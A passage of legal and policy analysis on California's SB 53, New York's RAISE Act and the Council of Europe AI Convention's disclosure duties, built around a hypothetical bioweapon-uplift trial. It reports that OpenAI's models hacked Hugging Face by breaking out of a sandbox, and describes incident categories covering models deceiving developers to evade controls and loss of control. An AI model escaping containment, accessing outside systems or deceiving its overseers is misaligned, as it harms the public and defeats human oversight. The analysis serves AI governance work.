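These thresholds exclude an attack that would kill 30 people and seriously injure 15, as well as a series of separate cyberattacks costing $400 million each. Information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model does not count, and neither does a fall in share prices. Harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess, is not covered.

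### What companies publish and what they report in confidence

A large frontier developer must write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments, the security of unreleased models and the risks of internal use. The Act does not set the thresholds or prescribe any test. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

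California therefore lets companies write their own rules but makes it illegal to break them. This provision would allow a rewrite as large as Anthropic's in February 2026, as long as the company explained it in time.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer that releases a new or substantially modified frontier model must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses, any restrictions on those uses, and a way for people to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card can serve as the report. In effect, SB 53 has made compulsory the part of the card that companies already wrote most about. It does not require information on training data, but a separate California law, AB 2013, requires a summary of that data.

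Under SB 53, releasing a model means making it available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's staff use needs no transparency report. The law still deals with internal use far more clearly than the Convention does. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must limit access to these summaries, which are exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist could not obtain any that cover Anthropic's Model 2 or the model behind OpenAI's topology papers.

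Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The Act recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
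- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- deception by a model to get round its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Convention's commentary accepts similar grounds for secrecy. California also usefully requires the company to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

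Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaking these rules, up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model would have to publish a basic transparency report but would face no fine under the Act if it did not.

### Whistleblowers, and the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

SB 53 protects "covered employees", the people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not silence or punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An employee who sues over a dismissal must show that the report probably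 contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 may well have been covered employees. But the Act protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate, and METR, the evaluator at the centre of the dispute, is none of these. If the researchers had also raised a qualifying danger with their managers, the Act could protect those conversations, and OpenAI might have to prove that it had another reason for the dismissals. That would still put the researchers in a stronger position than the Convention does.

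### The first year: two complaints and a hack

Anthropic and OpenAI each responded to the Act by writing a second framework alongside its existing one. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before the Act took effect, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its Preparedness Framework. With two frameworks, a company can separate what the law requires from what it hopes to do, but outsiders have a harder time telling which rules it must follow.

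The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first complaint in February 2026, about the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity. According to the news summary *OpenAI appears to have violated California's AI safety law*, Midas alleged that OpenAI released it without the safeguards that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work on its own for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the second ability.

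According to Fortune (2026), Midas replied that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. Midas's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The attorney general's office told the magazine that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. A company that writes its own obligations is also the first to interpret them, and a court will review that interpretation only if the attorney general sues.

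The second complaint seems stronger. Forlini and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that OpenAI committed in its new framework to assess each new model and assign it a tier from one to three for each of four risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. But OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. Midas alleges at least three breaches of SB 53 in 2026.

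OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit legal requirements. That answer could hold for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which OpenAI rated under the Preparedness Framework, but not for loss of control or manipulation, for which that framework has no rating. Either OpenAI did not assess those two risks, which would break its own framework, or it left the results out of its transparency reports. OpenAI cannot rely on a good-faith defence, because the Act allows one only for false or misleading statements. Even if a court found three violations, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, which is small for a company with more than a billion weekly users.

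The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July exposed a different weakness. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, although it was close to what the Act's drafters feared. This is unsurprising given the definitions, since there were no reports of injuries or of a billion dollars in damage, and a model can break out of a sandbox without deceiving its developer.

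Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 after the hack. Lowering the damage threshold, or adding any unauthorised access to outside systems to the list of incidents, would fix this gap.

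The office of the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena for details of its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reported on 16 November that Bonta had sued, arguing that a lack of safeguards led to the hack. SB 53 alone would be an awkward basis for that argument, because it does not require any particular safeguard. The state would have to show that OpenAI had broken a promise in its framework or misled the public. No public report up to early December mentions a penalty under the Act.

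By 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing yearly reports on the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both sets of reports will contain only anonymised and aggregated information.

### New York's version

Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. New York has already copied much of the law's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amended act closely tracks SB 53 (law firm Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026).

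The definitions of catastrophic risk, frontier model and large frontier developer are the same, down to the numbers, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that contains the amendments. So are most of the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and redactions. New York is stricter in several ways:

- Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they determine, or have enough facts to reasonably believe, that one has occurred.
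- A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must agree to any schedule other than quarterly for summaries of internal-use risks. It can also add reporting and publication requirements.
- Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which names their main owners and a contact person, and paying a share of the office's costs.
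- Penalties rise to $3 million for each violation after the first.

The office's rule-making power could be the most important of these, because New York could require more information without waiting for its legislature if another hack exposed a gap. But the amended Act has no counterpart to SB 53's whistleblower chapter.

A registration rule also gives New York a simple way to find out which companies are covered. Under California's SB 53, a company decides for itself whether it used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, and outsiders have little means of checking.

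### Claude models below 10²⁶

Both states count the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Suppose a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The laws cover the model because the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, even though neither stage passes the threshold alone. Updates can also take a model past the threshold, so SB 53 might cover the version released in autumn but not the one released in spring.

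Most of the Claude models released in 2026 seem to fall outside both states' definition of a frontier model, even when later training is counted. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed data on its training runs in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as part of a debate about how developers could agree to slow down. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the year's Claude models, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ calculations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on LessWrong, points to a clarification on social media that this figure includes reinforcement learning.

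Outsiders have had to guess which ones. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the same discussion, reads the statement as consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10²⁶ calculations. He thinks some of the Opus 4 models, and possibly Opus 5, used less. Anthropic's smaller and cheaper models presumably did too.

If that is right, SB 53 still covers Anthropic's most capable models and the company itself. But for a Claude model below the threshold, the Act does not require Anthropic to produce a transparency report, summarize internal-use risks or report incidents, though it encourages developers to report incidents voluntarily. Any system card for such a model is also voluntary under the Act. The whistleblower chapter applies more broadly, to all general-purpose models that a frontier developer makes.

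A company whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under either state's law, however dangerous the models were. This gap is likely to grow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that better algorithms gradually reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability, which weakens the link between a fixed threshold and risk. Nesov roughly estimates that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and that newer methods need only a third as many. If so, a company could now match it with about 10²⁶, and one more improvement of that size would put an equally capable model well below the threshold.

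The EU's threshold is a tenth as high, and the European Commission can designate models below it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, once a year from 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. A compute threshold helps companies tell in advance because they plan their computing budgets before training but learn what a model can do only by testing it.

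Kaplan's data suggest why a law should not rely on computing power or pretraining results alone. According to Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. To pace development, Anthropic proposes combining tests of finished models' abilities, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI contributes to building new systems, with independent evaluators inside the companies. California could adapt this by keeping a compute threshold, so that companies know early whether the law covers them, and adding an ability test for models below it. A company could then not escape the law just by training more efficiently.

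### What an affected person gets

SB 53 and the RAISE Act are much more specific than the Convention about companies and catastrophes, but they are of little use to an individual.

| | The Convention, for a Party | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duties | States and the EU | Companies |
| Harm covered | Interference with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with no minimum number of victims | Mainly incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
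| Notice that one is dealing with AI | Parties must seek to ensure it, as appropriate | None |
| Information for contesting a decision | Yes, if AI made or substantially informed the decision | None |
| Complaints | An effective possibility of complaining to an authority | Anyone can report a critical safety incident, but the state need not review the report |
| Remedy | Required where human rights law already requires one | No new claim for victims, though existing claims remain |
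| Enforcement | Reports to other governments, and no court | Civil penalties that the attorney general seeks in court |

Elena, the hypothetical claimant who was refused a disability benefit by an official using an AI assistant, would get nothing from either law. The agency did not develop the model, and her loss is far below the threshold. The parents of Adam Raine, who died after months of conversations with ChatGPT, would do little better. A single death is enough for a critical safety incident if a developer loses control of a model, but the parents would have to argue that OpenAI had lost control of a chatbot talking to a customer, which is a strained reading of the term.

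Victims of a real catastrophe would learn little more. Suppose a frontier model, acting without human oversight, shuts down a hospital's computers and 60 patients suffer serious injuries. The developer must report the incident to the state, but a patient cannot obtain the report under public records law, and the annual summary will not identify the incident. The patient can still sue for negligence, and if the company ignored its own published framework, that document might help as evidence. The RAISE Act bars private lawsuits based on violations of the Act, and only the attorney general can recover penalties under SB 53.

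These two laws alone do not fairly represent how the states protect individuals. Since January 2026 another Californian law, SB 243, has required companies that run companion chatbots to tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise. It also requires a protocol for conversations about suicide, and injured users can sue. SB 243 is much closer to Articles 14 and 15 of the Convention, but it covers only companion chatbots and would not help Elena either.

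### Federal attempts to override state law

In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump issued an executive order on 11 December, eight days before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order directs federal agencies to challenge state laws that they think impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to the law firm DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself. An agency has to persuade a court, or Congress has to pass a statute, and by early December 2026 Congress had not overridden either state's Act. The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it cannot override either Act.

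*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that on 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would override some state laws, would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic acknowledged that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

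A federal override could improve disclosure if it set a lower compute threshold than SB 53 and required public reporting of incidents. If it only removed state duties, the public would have to rely on voluntary promises. The November 2026 elections made a stronger federal law somewhat more likely. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

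California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least equivalent to the state's, and companies may then comply with the federal standard instead. New York's office has the same option, but companies must still send it copies of their federal reports.

### Could state laws count as American measures?

If the United States ratified the Convention, it could point to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as part of its response to catastrophic risk. Article 1(2) accepts "legislative, administrative or other measures" and does not require a national legislature to adopt them. International law treats the acts of a state legislature as acts of the United States. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so its law reaches a large share of the industry.

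Where the US government lacked the power to act, it could use the reservation for federal states in Article 33. The treaty would still apply to the federal government. The federal government would also have to give state authorities a favourable opinion of the provisions within their jurisdiction. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention has a similar clause, which the United States used when it ratified in 2006.

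The clause in Article 33 would probably not excuse federal inaction on frontier AI. Congress can regulate commerce between the states, which includes selling a model across the country. The US government could hardly tell the other Parties that regulating frontier AI was California's responsibility while trying to stop California from doing so. It could more plausibly rely on the clause for matters that American states traditionally handle, such as policing or the procedures of their own benefit agencies.

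These two laws would also cover only part of what the treaty would require of the United States. They do not deal with hiring, credit or surveillance, and they omit the many models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations. The United States would need to add other state and federal laws to the list. It would also need an independent body under Article 26 to check compliance with the treaty as a whole.

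If Congress overrode the state disclosure duties, the United States could no longer cite them, and it could not blame the gap on federalism because Congress would have created it. It would have to name a federal measure that addressed the same risks. The Accord might be a candidate, but it would replace duties backed by penalties with promises.

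## Does the treaty require disclosure of catastrophic-risk evaluations?

Any duty to disclose a catastrophic-risk evaluation would have to come from the Convention's general provisions. On the best reading, a Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies must make sure some public authority can obtain these evaluations. The duty to tell other governments is much looser, and there is probably no duty to tell the public.

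In a hypothetical case, a developer in Oslo plans to release a general-purpose model in three weeks. As a last check, it recruits 100 people with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless exercise that requires some of the skills needed to make a biological weapon. Half use the model and the internet, and half use the internet alone. Eighteen people in the first group complete the exercise, compared with three in the second. The developer concludes that its model gives novices real help. It adds filters, which its own testers can still sometimes bypass, and keeps to the release date.

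### Is the treaty in force, and does it reach the company?

The Convention would not currently oblige Norway to do anything about this test, because the Convention is not in force and Norway has signed but not ratified it. Under general international law, a state that has signed a treaty should not defeat the treaty's object and purpose while deciding whether to ratify. Norway would be very unlikely to do that by staying silent about one company's test.

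Suppose Norway has ratified and the Convention is in force. Norway's declaration extends its duties on transparency, remedies and risk management to the developer. If the developer were in Kyiv, Ukraine could address the risk through "other appropriate measures" instead. If the developer were in San Francisco, the treaty would not oblige the United States to act, but Norway could still regulate the sale of the model in Norway.

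### When does a weapons test count as national security?

The test concerns a weapon, so a government might argue that the treaty does not cover it. Under Article 3(2), a Party need not apply the Convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" altogether.

A Party may exclude national security activities from the treaty, but those activities must still be consistent with international law, including human rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions. The exclusion can apply regardless of who carries out the activities (para. 32 of the Council of Europe's commentary), so it could cover a private laboratory that studies pathogens for an intelligence service. The defence exclusion has no conditions. The drafters took its wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which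 keeps defence out of the organisation's work, and they noted that other international law still applies to military AI (para. 36).

Neither exclusion fits the Oslo developer, which ran its trial to decide whether to sell a chatbot. Article 3(2) concerns activities that protect national security, and a commercial release does not become one merely because the danger found in the trial could threaten Norway's security.

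Paragraph 32 expressly keeps dual-use systems, which have both security and civilian purposes, within the treaty insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. If the developer also sold its model to the Norwegian armed forces, the Convention would not cover the military's use of it, but it would still cover the public version. The developer's trial would not fall outside the treaty just because the armed forces had also read the results. Ordinary police work against crime and threats to public security also stays within the treaty, unless national security interests are at stake.

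It would be harder to decide whether the treaty covers the test if Norway's security service had helped to design it and supplied secret information about pathogens. The service's own contribution would probably fall under the exclusion. The government might then classify the entire result as secret, but the treaty would still cover the company's part of the work. Norway could also argue that security justifies limiting disclosure, which paragraphs 62 and 99 of the commentary accept even when the Convention applies. This second argument is more likely to matter in practice, because it lets a government accept that the treaty covers a test and still restrict who sees the results.

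The research exemption in Article 3(3) might also cover the trial while the model is unreleased, but not after the release.

### Four possible recipients

The answer differs for each group that might want the result. The table assumes that Norway is a Party and that no exclusion applies.

| Recipient | Provisions that could apply | Must Norway ensure disclosure? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A regulator | Articles 14(2)(a), 16(2)(f) and 26 | Yes, at least when the regulator asks |
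| The public | Articles 8 and 19 | Probably not |
| Other Parties | Article 25(2) | Only "as appropriate", and only what Norway knows |
| Affected persons | Article 14(2) | Not before an attack, and perhaps in part after one |

#### A regulator

Article 16(2)(f) requires Norway's measures to include documentation of potential impacts, so the developer would have to record the result. Article 14(2)(a) also requires Norway to ensure that relevant information about systems with "the potential to significantly affect human rights" reaches the bodies authorised to see it. A model that helps novices develop a biological weapon has that potential, since an attack could kill people.

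A government could object that Article 14(2) exists to support remedies, and that nobody needs the result of this trial to make a complaint. It could also point out that national law decides which bodies have access. But Norway would have to authorise at least one body, because Article 26 requires an independent mechanism with the powers it needs to oversee compliance. A body that could never see a company's risk documentation could not check whether that documentation existed.

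Norway must therefore give at least one authority the power to obtain the result. It is much less clear that the developer must disclose it without being asked, or before the release. This gap is serious in the example because the regulator has three weeks and does not know there is anything to ask for. An annual inspection might find the file eleven months after the release. Norway could close the gap by requiring developers to report any result above a set threshold, but the Convention does not say that it must.

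Ukraine would have more discretion, because its oversight body would check only whether the government was addressing private-sector risks in some suitable way. The government might answer that developers had agreed to share their results voluntarily, which would be reasonable if they did share them.

#### The public

Article 8 requires adequate transparency, and paragraph 58 of the commentary says this should include telling "persons concerned" about the risks of using a system. The drafters probably had in mind people affected by important decisions, since the same sentence deals with how far automation contributes to those decisions. In a sense, though, everyone is concerned, because anyone could be a victim of an engineered pathogen. Paragraph 109 mentions public reporting, where appropriate, but only of adverse impacts, and the danger that the Oslo trial revealed has not yet harmed anyone.

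Article 19 offers some further support. Parties must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion, as appropriate, and the drafters included risks among the possible subjects (para. 119). People can't sensibly discuss whether companies should release models that help novices make weapons without knowing that such models exist. But each Party chooses the topics and frequency of these consultations (para. 121), so Norway could comply by publishing a general report that did not name the developer or the model.

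Norway could also require partial disclosure. The developer would announce that the model had crossed its threshold, describe the safeguards in general terms, and explain why it still thought the release was acceptable, but leave out the exercise itself and the ways its testers got round the filters. Even a short announcement is risky, because attackers learn which model to try. Delaying publication until the filters work better could be justified, but someone outside the company should decide when the delay ends, because otherwise a developer whose filters never quite worked would never have to publish.

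#### Other governments

A pathogen could spread far beyond the country where a company trained its model, and people abroad could use the model from the day of its release. Other governments therefore have a strong interest in the Oslo result. Article 25(2) comes closest to meeting that interest. Under it, parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" on aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This includes risks that have arisen "in research contexts and in relation to the private sector", which fits the Oslo trial well.

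Article 25(2) has two advantages over the provisions on transparency. It is in Chapter VII, so it applies whichever option a Party has chosen for private companies. The research exemption in Article 3(3) also doesn't apply to it, so Norway could not refuse to share a result because the model was still unreleased. But the exclusions for national security and defence make no exception for Article 25(2), so if Norway learned about the danger from a secret military project, the article would not require it to tell anyone.

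The drafters wanted the exchange to cover measures against risks as well as the risks themselves (para. 139). Norway might therefore tell other Parties which filters had worked. Article 25(2) also encourages Parties to involve other states, so Norway could include the United States even if that country never ratified the treaty.

But "as appropriate" leaves the decision largely to the government that holds the information. Article 25(2) sets no deadline, creates no secure channel for sharing secrets, and gives other Parties no right to see a particular document. Norway might decide to wait until the developer had fixed its filters, or to tell only the governments it trusted most. Still, refusing to share anything about a grave danger abroad would be hard to defend, because the article says "shall".

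Norway could not share a result that it had no power to obtain, and Article 25(2) does not expressly require a Party to collect anything. A government that did not know about the Oslo trial would not breach the article by failing to mention it.

Other treaties address this problem explicitly. The International Health Regulations, the main global agreement on the spread of disease, require states to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency, and to build the capacity to detect such events. The Convention has the beginnings of a duty to share information about risks, but no matching duty to detect them.

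Part of that second duty can still be inferred from other articles. A Party that applies Article 16 to companies needs measures to identify risks, and Article 26 requires an oversight body with adequate powers. Together these should give Norway a way to obtain the result, and Article 25(2) would then apply to that result. Ukraine could more easily remain unaware of the result. Article 25(2)'s reference to the private sector suggests that the drafters expected governments to learn something about companies' risks, but they could do so from published system cards, their own tests or voluntary cooperation.

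A government institute may also have obtained a result through a developer's voluntary cooperation, under a confidentiality agreement. A private contract would not normally excuse the government for breaking a treaty, but the government could argue that sharing the result would be inappropriate because developers would stop cooperating if it broke its promises. A well-drafted agreement would let the institute warn other governments about severe dangers without passing on the details.

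Article 24 requires Parties to report regularly on what they have done to apply the treaty, but these reports would not solve the problem. Norway could report that it had created a regulator for frontier models without mentioning any test. The first report may also come two years after a Party joins, which is far too late for a release in three weeks.

#### People at risk and people harmed

Before an attack, Article 14 gives a resident of Oslo little basis for demanding the result of a catastrophic-risk evaluation, because the model has made no decision about her and nobody has violated her rights.

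Suppose that a year after the release someone uses the model to make a pathogen, and 40 people in Bergen die. Their families are now plainly affected, and would want to know whether the developer or the authorities had foreseen the danger. If the state failed in its duty to protect life, Article 14(1) would require an effective remedy to the extent that human rights law already does, and the test result could be important evidence. Norway might still withhold the technical details for security reasons, but it would have more trouble justifying secrecy about the date of the test, its overall conclusion and who knew of it.

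### The right to life as the basis for a stronger duty

The best argument for more disclosure begins with the right to life. Under Articles 1(2) and 16(2)(b), severity counts as well as probability, and mass death is about as severe as harm can be. Suppose Norwegian officials estimate a one in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use the model to kill a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year, which no regulator would ignore in a medicine or a car. The Convention does not require Parties to multiply the two numbers, and both would be guesses. But a government that dismissed the risk only because it was improbable would be ignoring its severity, which the treaty also requires it to consider.

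Article 4 strengthens the argument because it requires Parties to keep AI activities consistent with their existing obligations to protect human rights. The UN Human Rights Committee monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Its General Comment 36 (2018), which interprets the right to life, says that states must take all necessary measures to stop weapons of mass destruction from spreading, including to non-state actors. The committee's general comments are not binding, but this one makes it hard to argue that biological weapons have nothing to do with human rights.

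The drafters also knew about this danger, because they took into account the G7's October 2023 code of conduct for developers of advanced AI (commentary, para. 7). Under that code, developers should assess whether their systems make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and publish reports on their systems' capabilities and limitations. A sceptic could draw the opposite conclusion, since the drafters had this text on weapons and did not copy it. But the commentary's remark that AI will bring challenges "not yet foreseeable" (para. 10) suggests that they did not mean their own examples to be exhaustive.

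Silja Voeneky, a professor of international law, argued in *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018) that human rights should guide how states govern such risks. Stoyanova cites several writers who argue that positive obligations require states to regulate AI better, but her own article is about AI in general, not extreme risks.

### What the European Court of Human Rights has required

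The court had not yet ruled on harm caused by an AI system when Stoyanova wrote in 2025, but it has decided several cases about governments that failed to warn people of a danger.

*Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998) concerned a chemical factory about a kilometre from the town of Manfredonia. An accident there in 1976 released arsenic compounds, and 150 people were hospitalised with acute poisoning. The authorities later classified the factory as high-risk but did not tell residents what the dangers were or what to do in an emergency. The court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, because the residents had waited years for essential information that would have let them judge the risk of staying. It rejected their claim under freedom of expression because, in those circumstances, that right did not oblige the state to collect and distribute information on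 its own initiative.

In *McGinley and Egan v. United Kingdom* (1998), two former servicemen blamed their health problems on British nuclear tests at Christmas Island in the 1950s. They complained that the government had withheld records about radiation. The court held that a government that engages in hazardous activities that might have hidden effects on health must give those involved an effective and accessible procedure for seeking information. The men lost because such a procedure existed and they had not used it. In *Roche v. United Kingdom* (2005), the court applied the same principle to a soldier who had taken part in mustard gas and nerve gas tests, and found a violation.

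*Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) was about a rubbish tip in Istanbul where an expert report had warned that methane could explode. Nearly two years later it did, and 39 people in the slum below died, including nine of the applicant's relatives. The court held that the state's duty to protect life applies to "any activity, whether public or not," that may endanger it. The authorities had known of the danger but had neither taken the necessary precautions nor shown that they had warned the residents. In the court's view, a warning would not have been enough without practical measures. The court also criticised Turkey's treatment of the officials responsible, after a Turkish court had given two mayors suspended fines worth less than ten euros each.

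The most useful ruling for the Oslo example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025). For decades, criminal groups, businesses and individuals had dumped, buried and burned waste in an area near Naples where about 2.9 million people live. The authorities had known about the dumping since at least the early 1990s, and a parliamentary commission noted rising cancer rates in 1996. The next year an informer told parliament about large-scale burial of hazardous waste, but his statements remained a state secret until 2013.

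Italy argued that nobody had proved a link between the pollution and any particular applicant's illness. The court did not require such proof. It accepted that there was a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, which was enough to trigger a duty to act. Scientific uncertainty about the precise effects did not remove that duty, because investigating the risk was an important part of it. Otherwise, a state could fail to investigate and then rely on its own ignorance (para. 391).

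The court said Italy should have mapped the pollution, managed the risks, studied the effects on health, combated the dumping, and given residents timely information to assess the danger to themselves (para. 395). Italy had a wide choice of practical measures, but the court could still judge whether it had acted with enough diligence. The court found that Italy had violated the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning Italy* (2025), a short notice about the ruling, lists an independent monitoring mechanism and a public information platform among the measures the court indicated. Italy has two years from April 2025, when the judgment became final, to carry them out.

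Heri (2025), in *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters*, notes that this was the first pollution case in which the court found a violation of the right to life. The judgment also went further than earlier ones in addressing harm caused by the illegal conduct of many private actors. That makes it a closer match for the misuse of an AI model than a case about a licensed factory. Heri nonetheless sees the judgment as an extension of existing doctrine, not a revolution.

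### Do those rulings reach the Oslo test?

Norway is a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so its courts would have to take these rulings seriously. But all of them concern hazards in a known place, or activities in which the state itself had exposed people to danger. Residents near Naples had lived for years with pollution that the court called "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable". The Oslo model has not harmed anybody, and the trial does not identify a likely attacker, target or date. For the model to contribute to harm, someone would also have to choose to commit a terrible crime, obtain materials and succeed.

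According to Stoyanova, whether a state has breached a positive obligation depends on what it knew about the risk, on causation, and on whether further measures would have been reasonable. The ruling against Italy helps the case for disclosure on the question of knowledge. Norway may not know about this trial, but developers and governments have warned for years that models might help people make biological weapons. A government that knows of this general danger and chooses not to ask about individual models somewhat resembles one that knows of illegal dumping and chooses not to test the soil. The comparison is imperfect because Italian officials had evidence of actual dumping and rising cancer rates.

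Causation is the weakest part of the argument. The trial shows that the model improves novices' performance in an exercise, but it does not show that an attack is likely. The court accepted that there was a risk to life near Naples without proof of individual harm, but the dangerous activity there was already happening on a large scale. A judge could reasonably decide that the danger in Oslo was too remote.

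Reasonableness favours confidential disclosure to a regulator, because the developer already has the result and could send it in minutes. The regulator could then ask for better filters, consult experts or warn hospitals. Publication is harder to justify, because most members of the public could do little with the information. Residents near the factory in Manfredonia could have moved away or learned what to do in an accident, but most people in Oslo could not act on the news that a chatbot had helped 18 novices with a laboratory exercise. Public health agencies could make much better use of the warning, so they should be priority recipients.

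A resident would also struggle to bring a case before an attack. In the Naples case, the court rejected claims from people who had not shown that they or their relatives lived in the affected municipalities, and it refused to let local associations sue. If a danger threatens everyone equally, it may be that nobody has a strong enough claim to be a victim, so Norway could have a duty that no individual could enforce before an attack.

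### The case against, and how strong it is

Opponents' simplest argument is that the drafters did not intend to create new human rights obligations (para. 13), and that no existing human right expressly entitles anyone to see a company's weapons test. This is a good answer to the claim that the Convention gives every citizen a right to see the Oslo result. It is less persuasive against giving a regulator access, because the same paragraph describes the duties in Chapters II to VI as legally binding and meant to make existing rights effective, and documenting and overseeing risks to life is a way of protecting an existing right.

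A government could also rely on its wide discretion and point to its criminal law and pathogen controls, but these would not reveal that a new model had made the threat worse. The ruling against Italy shows that a court can respect a government's choice of methods and still find its overall response too slow and fragmented.

A more serious objection is that voluntary measures could be enough, since paragraph 29 of the commentary expressly allows them for private companies. If every developer promised to send dangerous results to the government and kept that promise, compulsory disclosure would add little. But the Oslo developer wants to release its model in three weeks and has a commercial reason to withhold such results.

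The strongest objection to disclosure is that it could help attackers. A detailed report could show people which tasks the model makes easier and how to get around its filters. Sharing it with a regulator or 20 governments would also create more copies that could be stolen. According to paragraph 62 of the commentary, Parties should balance transparency against such concerns, so a Party that forced the developer to publish everything would be applying the treaty badly. The objection does not rule out a short report to a few cleared officials. Governments can also use secrecy to hide their own inaction, as Italy did when it kept the informer's statements secret for 16 years.

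On balance, the right to life considerably strengthens the case for informing a regulator and gives Norway a good reason to require notice before the release. It also somewhat strengthens the duty to warn other governments, but it does not turn the Convention's general wording on transparency into a duty to publish the test.

### Signatories outside the European Convention on Human Rights

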